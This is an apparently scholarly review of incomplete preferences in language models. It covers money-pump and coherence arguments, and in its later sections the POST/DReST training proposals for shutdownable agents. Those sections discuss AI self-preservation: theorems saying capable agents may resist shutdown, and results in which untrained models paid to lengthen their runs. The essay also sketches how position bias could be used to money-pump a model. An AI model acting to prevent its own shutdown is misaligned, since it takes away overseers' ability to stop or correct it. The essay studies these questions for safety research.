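If a model's preferences are complete, indifference is transitive, so its "Equal Preference" answers can be checked for consistency with its other answers. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model with complete preferences called 70% of those pairs equal, at least 14 of the values would have to be tied with one another. If the "Equal Preference" answers did not form such groups, they would reflect something other than indifference.

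Mahajan and colleagues mainly compared a model's general ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When every choice was forced, the two rankings often matched poorly. They matched much better when models could give neutral answers to the general questions and the researchers left out the pairs that received them. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So the answers a model gives only when it can't stay neutral seem to predict little about its other choices. We would expect this if the model's preferences were incomplete over those pairs, but also if the pairs were near-ties in a single utility.

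When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This drop is weak evidence of conflicting values, because the rankings then rested on the few non-neutral choices that remained.

Letting models decline sometimes has little effect on the preferences they express. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to questions that test for social bias. Models used the option, but their preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points, and the answers they did give closely resembled those they gave when forced to choose.

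A model may also decline because it dislikes both options. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, an online essay from March 2026, Gambee asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to do. The twelve tasks ranged from writing a poem to planning sabotage at nuclear power plants, and one was to do nothing. One format let the models answer freely, so they could refuse both tasks, while the other required them to name one.

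When they could answer freely, both models often refused to choose between tasks they disliked. Offered Holocaust denial or extremist indoctrination, Haiku replied, "I don't have hidden preferences between bad options." Taken at face value, this describes a gap in its preferences or indifference. But a model that ranked refusing above both tasks would also refuse, even if it thought one much worse than the other. Slama and colleagues' results fit this explanation too, since their models declined more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

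Gambee fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers, with the score for doing nothing fixed at zero. Every task's score had the same sign in both formats, but the sizes differed substantially. Whether a model prefers a task to doing nothing therefore seems more stable than the strength of that preference.

### Gaps in someone else's preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise gaps in someone else's preferences. They gave four models a description of someone's preferences and asked questions about it, some of which had no answer. A model could recognise such gaps in others without having any in its own preferences, or have them and fail to recognise them in others.

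Suppose someone ranks apples first, then bananas, cherries and dates. This ranking does not settle whether she would prefer an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry, because the first pair contains both the best fruit and the worst. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle had twenty. They usually did not mention that this was an assumption.

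The models made different mistakes when the description was a list of comparisons with some pairs missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ranked pairs whose order the list did not determine, for example by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open-weight 120B model tended to call two items incomparable even when a chain of comparisons connected them.

These results concern reasoning about a stranger's preferences, so they are not evidence that the models' own preferences are complete or incomplete. They do matter for how an experimenter words the option to decline. When Hosseini and colleagues added "there is not enough information to decide" to the possible answers, Gemini became better at recognising questions that the list left open, but Claude began to choose that answer even when the list was enough to decide. The available answers might influence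 a model just as easily when it is asked about its own preferences.

### Trained neutrality

Developers train many models to avoid taking sides on contested questions and to refuse harmful requests. A model might therefore have learned to decline on certain topics with a polite stock reply, while its other choices still follow a complete ranking. Mahajan and colleagues found large differences between model families on the same questions, which fits this explanation. So does the clustering of refusals on harmful tasks in Gambee's experiment.

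Several comparisons could show whether a model declines to choose because it learned a formula in neutrality training or because its preferences have a gap. A formula should depend on the topic, so a model that declines to rank two religious policies should also decline when one is plainly a better version of the other. A model with a gap should still prefer the better version. Gaps should also appear in choices that neutrality training hardly covers, such as between a kayak and a horse, and a large enough improvement to one option should close them. Testing the same model before and after neutrality training would show how much of the declining the training added.

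Evidence that training caused the neutral answers would not settle whether the model's preferences are incomplete. If "preference" means a pattern in choices, training can create a gap, where the model ranks neither option above the other, as well as conceal a ranking. The deciding evidence is how the model chooses when it must pick one. If it declines to rank A+ and B but picks A+ 90% of the time under forced choice, it probably ranked A+ higher all along. If its forced choices stay near one half even when either option is slightly improved, its preferences have a gap, even if training caused it.

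## Whether incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable

If a language model has gaps in its preferences, they may not last. A well-known argument about advanced AI holds that an agent without a single utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it values, so capable agents will end up with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve someone badly even if each choice seems well suited to her concerns. Whether preference gaps lead to this depends on how the agent chooses over the series.

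### The coherence argument

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If no expected-utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
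3. So some expected-utility function will represent the preferences of sufficiently advanced artificial agents.

Many writers add that such agents will seek power and resist shutdown, but that claim requires further premises. An essay from the research group AI Impacts defends a link between coherence arguments and goal-directedness, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

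Writers usually support the first premise by citing "coherence theorems". Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them establishes it:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Does not mention dominated strategies |
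| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability leave an agent open to bets that guarantee a loss | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

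The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness, which is the condition in dispute.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems are still relevant, that completeness seems reasonable, and that Thornley should describe a realistic system that is powerful, economically useful and has incomplete preferences. That request is fair, but it doesn't show that the first premise is true. John Wentworth had already suggested a financial market as a candidate. A market of traders who each maximise utility may leave no free money for anyone to take, yet have no utility function of its own. He later changed his mind about whether such a market would remain without one.

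### The money pump for completeness

To support the first premise, someone has to show that gaps lead to losses. Suppose the woman choosing a flat already has flat A, at (3, 1) for size and location. Flat B is at (1, 3), and A− is a slightly worse version of A, at (2.8, 0.8). She prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either of them. A letting agent then makes two offers, both of which she knows about in advance:

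1. He offers B in exchange for A. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. If she accepts, he offers A− in exchange for B. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

If she accepts both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this pump non-forcing, because her preferences allow her to accept each offer but don't require it. If she declines the second offer, the letting agent has merely given her B for A. Gustafsson therefore designs a version that he argues she must go along with. She starts with A again and knows about all four offers, but receives each one only if she declines the one before:

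| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A−−, which is worse than A− | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B−, which is worse than B | Keeps A |

She has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. Reasoning backwards from the end:

- At offer 4 she might take B− or keep A.
- At offer 3, declining could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B. Caution favours accepting B.
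- At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B, and might take either.
- At offer 1, declining could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get her anything she prefers to A−. Caution favours accepting A−.

So she accepts A−, although she could have kept A by declining everything.

This argument relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options she turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. Without it, the agent could refuse B− at offer 4 because she had already turned down B.

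The book also has a different aim from the coherence argument. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, and he holds that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. That likelihood matters a lot for a prediction about AI systems, because an agent that hardly ever meets a money pump will lose little from being vulnerable to one.

### Remembering what one turned down

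Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing something worse than an option you turned down earlier. Under this policy, if the woman has given up A for B, she refuses A−.

The policy also defeats Gustafsson's version. At offer 4 she refuses B− because she turned down B, and at offer 2 she refuses A−− because she turned down A−. Declining the first offer can then lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so declining is now the cautious choice.

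Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X to choose between Y and Z. It would not have done so if both were worse than X. If only Y is worse than X, the policy requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But since it prefers X to Y, transitivity would then make Z worse than X as well, contradicting the assumption that only Y is.

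The policy makes the agent's choices depend on its history. It lets a woman swap B for A− if she had B all along, but not if she gave up A to get B. Gustafsson would object that the past should not matter. But the coherence argument is about what advanced agents will do. If they are good enough at avoiding dominated strategies for its second premise to hold, they could presumably follow a policy this simple. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

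Looking back at earlier choices is not always enough to avoid exploitation. Suppose the woman has A, and the letting agent will offer her A+, an improved version of A, only if she first accepts B. If she swaps only for things she prefers to what she has, she declines B and misses A+. This rule, which Wentworth had earlier proposed for agents with incomplete preferences, protects her from the first money pump but not from this one.

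Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, therefore also has the agent look ahead. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if the result of another available sequence is better on at least one of the agent's utility functions and worse on none. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Here the rule excludes keeping A but allows both B and A+.

Uncertainty about later offers complicates this. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that she will be offered A+, which scores (3.2, 1.2). If she accepts B and takes A+ if it is offered, her expected scores are (2.1, 2.1), compared with (3, 1) if she keeps A. She has no preference between the two, so she may keep A.

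One reader objected that accepting B is still the better plan. Whether or not the offer comes, she ends up with something no worse than A, and if it comes she gets something better. Thornley replied that this principle leads to cycles. Consider four options whose results depend on a coin toss:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

On the reader's principle, option 1 beats option 2, because B is better than B− and unranked against A+. For similar reasons, option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1. An agent that followed the principle would therefore have cyclic preferences, which are easier to exploit than incomplete ones.

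### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent applies Richard Bradley's elimination rule to the plans still open to it. It then picks any remaining plan that was not dominated at an earlier stage. For example, suppose the woman has swapped A for B and is offered A−. Neither B nor A− is worse than the other, but A dominated A− when A was still available, so she keeps B.

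Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and stay the same over time, that its probabilities are precise, and that it has finitely many plans. An agent is invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen considers three ways of planning:

- An agent that makes a new plan at every step is invulnerable when there is no uncertainty. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
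- An agent that reasons backwards from the end is invulnerable under uncertainty even without that restriction.
- An agent that makes one plan at the start and sticks to it is invulnerable by construction.

Petersen also proves that an agent that reasons backwards can still miss sure gains if it doesn't follow the part of the rule about earlier stages.

These theorems refute the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid sure losses, but they do not show that any trained system follows such a rule. They also do not address the conflict Lederman describes between preference gaps and independence, which is a possible drawback of incompleteness that doesn't depend on a series of trades.

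### Whether such an agent acts as if its preferences were complete

Once the woman has given up A for B, she will refuse A− however often the letting agent offers it. If her earlier choices determine how she chooses between more and more pairs of options in this way, she might end up choosing just like someone with complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling.

In reply, he distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it happens to choose. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it could equally well have gone for the water. Similarly, an agent choosing from A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow. The agent isn't indifferent between B and A+, since it might still choose A+ if B+ were also available.

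The mule knew all its options from the start. For agents that discover choices they had not foreseen, Petersen proves limits on trammelling. If the new choices bring no new options, no trammelling occurs. If they do, the agent may still choose any of at least as many options as there are "comparability classes", which are groups of options that the agent can compare with each other but not with options in other groups.

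That second result relies on the strong assumption that comparability is transitive, since otherwise the options do not divide into such groups. A flat at (4, 4) is better than both A and B, so the woman can compare it with each of them, but she cannot compare A with B. The result therefore does not cover her preferences when that flat is an option. It also does not cover chance events.

Wentworth objected that safety depends on what the agent actually does. He argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. Petersen answered that the set of options the agent may choose has not shrunk.

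Each of them seems right about a different kind of evidence. An observer can usually find some utility function that fits a single run. If an agent swaps A for B, swaps back, and then declines B+, it may have a gap between A and B, or it may have ranked A first all along and known that it could get A back. Restarting the agent can reveal the difference, because an agent with a gap may choose differently the next time. This distinction matters for language models because they start afresh with every new conversation.

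Another objection is that anyone who can build an agent that follows Petersen's rule can also build an equally capable one with complete preferences, which would be simpler because it would not need the rule. That may well be true, but it would not push the more complicated agent towards complete preferences unless something selected for simplicity. Training might do so, but whether it does is an empirical question.

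Thornley acknowledges a related weakness, which is that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason to fill the gaps, but no reason to keep them either. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because changing them would lead to choices that are worse by their current preferences. Filling a gap would not lead to such choices.

### Committing to a ranking in advance

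Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. From best to worst, John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

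Invented numbers show what they lose. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They have four possible policies:

| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Ranking that would lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 50% | 50% | 0% | Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | 0% | 100% | 0% | David's |
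| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | 50% | 0% | 50% | John's |
| Accept both swaps | 0% | 50% | 50% | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

Their vetoes block both swaps. If they agree in advance to accept both, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni, which they both prefer, replaces mushroom. If one offer is more common than the other, each can give up his veto with a probability that keeps the share of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to complete preferences.

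Thornley replied that the veto causes the loss, and that the Caprice Rule already avoids it. In this example, an agent that applied the rule to whole policies would exclude only the policy of refusing both swaps. Each of the other three policies is the one an agent would follow if it had one of the three complete rankings that put pepperoni above mushroom. So whichever policy it picks, the agent will act as if it had complete preferences, but its own preferences do not determine which of the three rankings it will act on.

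Thornley also argues that such losses would not lead an agent to complete its own preferences. If the agent foresees its offers, it can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule. If it doesn't foresee them, it will not notice what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a designer with foresight could gain by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. But the original claim was that agents would make the change themselves, and a designer might have reasons to leave the preferences incomplete.

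Even a designer doesn't always gain by changing how often an agent chooses A over B. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, A+ is available only to agents that choose B first. In the second, B+ is available only to agents that choose A first. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. But if the first case has a probability of 60%, always choosing B reduces the chance of missing the improvement to 40%.

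Wentworth was not persuaded. He pointed out that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that in Thornley's examples the agent never prefers to keep the gaps in its preferences. The second objection is stronger, because slight outside pressure could then be enough to close those gaps. Wentworth's own argument also holds only if John and David expect the same mix of offers, and if their agreement is binding and requires little effort.

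### Cycles are easier to exploit

In the opening example of *Money-Pump Arguments*, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

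Someone with foresight can avoid this simple pump. If she sees that the second swap will lead to paying for A, she will stop at C, which she prefers to A with less money. Gustafsson therefore reverses the order of the offers. The professor starts with A and can immediately pay a small fee to keep it, an outcome we can call A−. If she declines, she can swap A for B. If she declines that too, she can swap A for C. If she declines all three offers, she keeps A for free.

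At the last offer she would take C over A, so at the second she is choosing between B and C, and takes B. At the first she is therefore choosing between A− and B, and takes A− if the fee is small enough. She pays for something she could have had for free, even though she foresaw everything. If a small payment never changes her preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her over a million dollars.

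A strict preference determines every step here, unlike in the pumps that exploit preferential gaps. She could stick to a plan to refuse every offer, but that would mean refusing C when she prefers it to A. An agent that uses Thornley's policy to avoid being exploited through its gaps never has to choose against a preference.

The same contrast matters for the sweetening pattern. Someone who insists on completeness has to explain the pattern by saying that the agent is indifferent between B and both A and A+, which makes its indifference intransitive. A penny should be enough to sway an indifferent agent. If it considers each offer on its own, it will swap A+ for B and a penny, then swap those for A and two pence. It loses overall if the improvement from A to A+ was worth more than two pence. An agent with gaps in its preferences may refuse both swaps. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees,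 Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly finds that sweetening arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete.

Other failures of transitivity are harder to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle that a money pump could use.

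Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity depends on how we interpret cases where someone cannot rank two options, such as careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. Her preferences may be incomplete, or they may be complete but indeterminate, so that nothing settles which ranking is hers. He concludes that the argument fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they can be indeterminate but must be complete.

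### What a language model would lose

The models of language-model preferences set out earlier make different predictions about a series of trades. Suppose a language model has A and can trade it for B. If it does, it can then trade B for A−. In a longer test, it gets 20 offers, each for an item of the other kind that is one step worse than the one it has. It can trade A for B−, then B− for A−−, and so on.

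Assume that it chooses evenly between A and B, and that under a single noisy utility it picks each version over the next worse one 90% of the time. In the mixtures, half the weight is on rankings that put every version of A above every version of B, and half on rankings that do the reverse. If the model considers each offer on its own, these assumptions imply:

| How the model chooses | Chance of ending with A− after two offers | Average number of swaps in 20 offers |
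|---|---|---|
| One utility with noise | 5% | 2 |
| A ranking redrawn at each choice | 25% | 10 |
| A ranking fixed for the conversation | 0% | 0.5 |
| A gap, settled by tossing a coin | 25% | 10 |
| A gap, with Thornley's policy | 0% | 1 |

These results come from calculations, not from measurements of any language model. A single swap from A to B− is no loss to an agent with a gap between the two, or to one that currently ranks B− above A. Repeated swaps are a loss, because they lead from A to much worse versions of A.

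Complete preferences at every moment are therefore not enough to protect a model from exploitation. A model that redraws its ranking at each choice always has complete preferences, yet it loses as much as one that chooses by coin toss. If it keeps the same ranking for the whole conversation, it loses nothing as judged by that ranking. A model with a single noisy utility also loses value, but more slowly.

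Thornley's policy requires a record of the options the model has turned down. The text of a conversation provides that record, but separate conversations usually do not share it. Even a model that can see its earlier choices might not use them to follow the policy.

The existing measurements mostly concern answers to separate questions. Mazeika and colleagues' largest models rarely gave cyclic answers, so a classic money pump would have few cycles to exploit. *Incoherent Values?*, which tests models on series of successively better options, is less reassuring. If a model picks A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+, someone could get it to trade A+ for B and B for A, then charge it to return to A+. But the study's headline figures don't show how often a majority choice reversed in this way.

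Position bias could be a more practical weakness, because a model with one complete ranking can have it too. Suppose three options have scores of 1.8, 0.9 and 0, and the model adds 1 to whichever comes first in the prompt. Someone who always lists the new option first can get the model to trade the best option for the middle one, since 1.9 is more than 1.8, and then the middle one for the worst, since 1 is more than 0.9. This would work only if the bias that experiments have found in questionnaires also affected trades.

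### Whether training would close the gaps

Training penalises these losses only if it includes series of choices and scores their final outcomes. Such training will favour any way of choosing that keeps the model from ending up with A− when it could have had A. A single ranking would do this, but so would a ranking that lasts through the conversation, or Thornley's policy. If the model has one noisy utility, its preferences are already complete, so training would only push it to choose more consistently.

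Wentworth and Lorell's argument does apply to a model that draws one ranking per conversation. Suppose half its conversations follow John's ranking of pizzas and half follow David's, with the same two offers as before. Overall, it ends up with mushroom 25% of the time, anchovy 50% and pepperoni 25%. If it always ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last, it would end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is better by both rankings. The model loses nothing within any one conversation, but a developer who scores results across many conversations, with any positive weight on each ranking, would favour the compromise ranking. This version seems to fit language models better than the original, because developers usually train them on many separate conversations.

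A single reward score pushes a model towards complete preferences more directly than money pumps do. If the reward for A is even slightly higher than the reward for B, training favours A whether or not anyone offers a series of trades. The data can also hide gaps in people's preferences before training begins. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them report that the two are incomparable. They call the resulting alignment procedure "flawed from the start".

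The measured evidence on training is narrower than these arguments. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning shows that developers can train a model towards a chosen utility function in one domain. It doesn't show that ordinary training does this across all of a model's choices. The decisiveness of Mazeika and colleagues' larger models doesn't show that training closes gaps in preferences either, because a model with no preference between two options can still choose the same one every time.

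## Agents trained to lack some preferences

Training with a single reward score might remove gaps in a model's preferences. One group of researchers has tried to create such gaps on purpose, to build agents that don't resist shutdown. Several theorems imply that capable agents with complete preferences will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in a particular way.

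### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of an agent's run until shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- the agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

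Suppose an agent is writing a policy memo. In a short run, the memo can score 6 or 7 out of 10, and in a long run it can score 8 or 10. Between two runs of the same length, the agent prefers the one with the higher score. It has no preference between any short run and any long run.

This is the sweetening pattern, and it shows that the agent has a preferential gap between the short 7 and the long 8. If it were indifferent between them, it would have to prefer the long 10 to the short 7, and it doesn't. Two rankings are enough to represent such preferences for any number of lengths, provided that the agent ranks all runs of the same length. Both rankings order runs of the same length by score, but one puts shorter runs first and the other puts longer runs first.

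### Paying to change the chance of shutdown

In practice, an agent seldom chooses exactly how long it will run, but its actions make early or late shutdown more or less likely. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, argue that a capable agent that satisfies POST will not sacrifice anything to change those chances, a condition they call Neutrality.

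For example, an agent drafting a speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time making late shutdown more likely, which changes the chances to 30% and 70% but lowers the scores to 3 and 8. An agent that maximises its expected score will do this, because the expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for early and late shutdown, finds that both would fall, and doesn't try to change the chances.

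To support this, Thornley and colleagues imagine an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues also prove that an agent that gives something up to shift probability between lengths follows a dominated policy, because it could have shifted the probabilities without giving anything up by choosing differently when it had a free choice of lengths. But they argue in the same appendix that competent agents never have such a choice in deployment, because they never rule out any length completely. The pressure to avoid the dominated policy would therefore have to come from training.

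Neutrality also conflicts with expected utility, even when the agent has a set of utility functions instead of one. Because of the gap, at least one function in the set ranks late shutdown higher, and it still does so after subtracting a small enough sacrifice made to get it. The agent would then have no preference about making the sacrifice, but Neutrality requires it to firmly refuse. Thornley and colleagues assume Lederman's Negative Dominance, which already conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete.

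Under a stronger condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up the utilities it expects at each length, without weighting them by how likely each length is. In the speech example, leaving the chances alone scores 4 + 9 = 13 and changing them scores 3 + 8 = 11. Every lottery over the same lengths gets a single score this way, so an agent with large gaps between trajectories could have complete preferences over all the choices it faces in deployment, though it would not maximise expected utility.

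### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, the researchers use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They test it mainly in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves between squares to collect coins. Stepping on a button delays shutdown. Training works as follows:

1. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before.
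2. The trainer divides the value of the coins it collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so the best result at any length is worth 1.
3. The trainer reduces this reward if the agent has already chosen that length often in the series, and increases it if the agent has chosen it rarely.

The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at this length.

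Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4 in a long one. Let λ be 0.9, and suppose the agent always takes the best coin for the length it chooses. The first run earns a reward of 1. The second earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if it is the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054 if it is not. Over two runs, always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.949, and choosing each length with probability 0.5 earns 2.001 on average. Alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent can't alternate reliably without remembering its last choice. An agent that chose the same length in all 32 runs of a series would earn only 0.20 on the last.

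The reward for a trajectory depends on the previous runs, so giving each trajectory a fixed score could not reproduce it. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises this reward chooses all trajectory lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

They measure these two properties separately. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an even split. The usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose, averaged over lengths according to how often it chooses them. With coins worth 2 and 4:

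| Behaviour | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button and takes the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Presses half the time and takes the best coin each time | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Presses a quarter of the time and takes the best coin each time | 0.81 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Presses half the time, but misses the coin in half its short runs | 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

### Results in gridworlds

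In their main gridworld, Thornley and colleagues trained ten simple agents with DReST and ten "default" agents with a reward equal to the coins' value. The DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, compared with 0.199 and 0.936 for the default agents. In another gridworld, DReST agents split their choices between the short run and the long run, even though the short run led to a coin worth 3 and the long run to a coin worth 1.

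Dividing by the most the agent could have collected requires knowing that maximum, which could be difficult in realistic tasks. Without this step, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 means the agent chooses the length it chooses less often about 11% of the time.

Each agent trained in only one gridworld, so no single agent had shown the sweetening pattern. One agent split its choices between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 2, while another split its choices between short and long runs when both coins were worth 1.

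Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, instead trained each agent on 976 gridworlds and tested it on 200 with new layouts. The agents were neural networks, which the researchers trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality on new layouts | Usefulness on new layouts | Usefulness in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
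| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| A2C, default | 0.000 | 0.635 | 0.911 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.921 |

The DReST agents did better on new layouts, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting. Training a default agent to act more randomly would be a good test of this explanation.

Neutrality generalised much better when agents trained on more varied gridworlds. In a shorter experiment with PPO, agents trained on only 34 gridworlds scored 0.846 for neutrality in training but 0.524 on new layouts. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies of those gridworlds raised the score on new layouts to 0.805.

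### Results in language models

Cullen and colleagues also described such choices in words to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They trained it with DReST on 400 prompts and tested it on 1,000 with larger coin values. It chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, while a default version always chose the best long option. The DReST model's average neutrality was 0.966, so its choices stayed close to even although the coin values varied from prompt to prompt, which is the sweetening pattern in a single model.

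An online account of a revised version of the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing memos, and tested them on different kinds of task. They then tested them on 500 prompts like the speech example, in which the model could give something up to make late shutdown more likely. The training included no choices between lotteries.

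| Model | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average probability of paying | Prompts where paying was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.009 | 1.000 | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 0.998 | 1.000 | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.709 | 0.944 | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 0.999 | 1.000 | 23% | 0% |

Training can therefore produce choices that resemble preference gaps and carry over to new tasks, at least in small models answering short multiple-choice questions. The models do not yet satisfy Neutrality, which requires that they never pay.

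### The cost of ignoring length

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a POST agent presses it only half the time. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares the POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. This person ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects how long it can work.

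Thorstad points out that the loss in coins has no upper limit. However, an agent that splits evenly between two lengths still collects at least half of what the best policy would. Cullen and colleagues concede that their score differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reply that a deployed agent would act like someone who is certain that she can't affect when she will die, and who can still work well in the time she has.

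That answers the worry about random behaviour in deployment, but the loss in deployment could be even larger. Suppose early shutdown has a 99% chance and yields 1, while late shutdown yields 1,000. A neutral agent would refuse to sacrifice even a tiny amount to reverse those chances, and so would lose about 99% of the expected value it could have had. The same refusal makes the agent safe to shut down. The loss seems acceptable where people can decide how long the agent should run, and harder to accept where the agent has to keep itself running to do its job.

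Thorstad also questions whether agents need incomplete preferences to accept shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent with complete preferences might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would go badly. As another alternative, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's other tasks.

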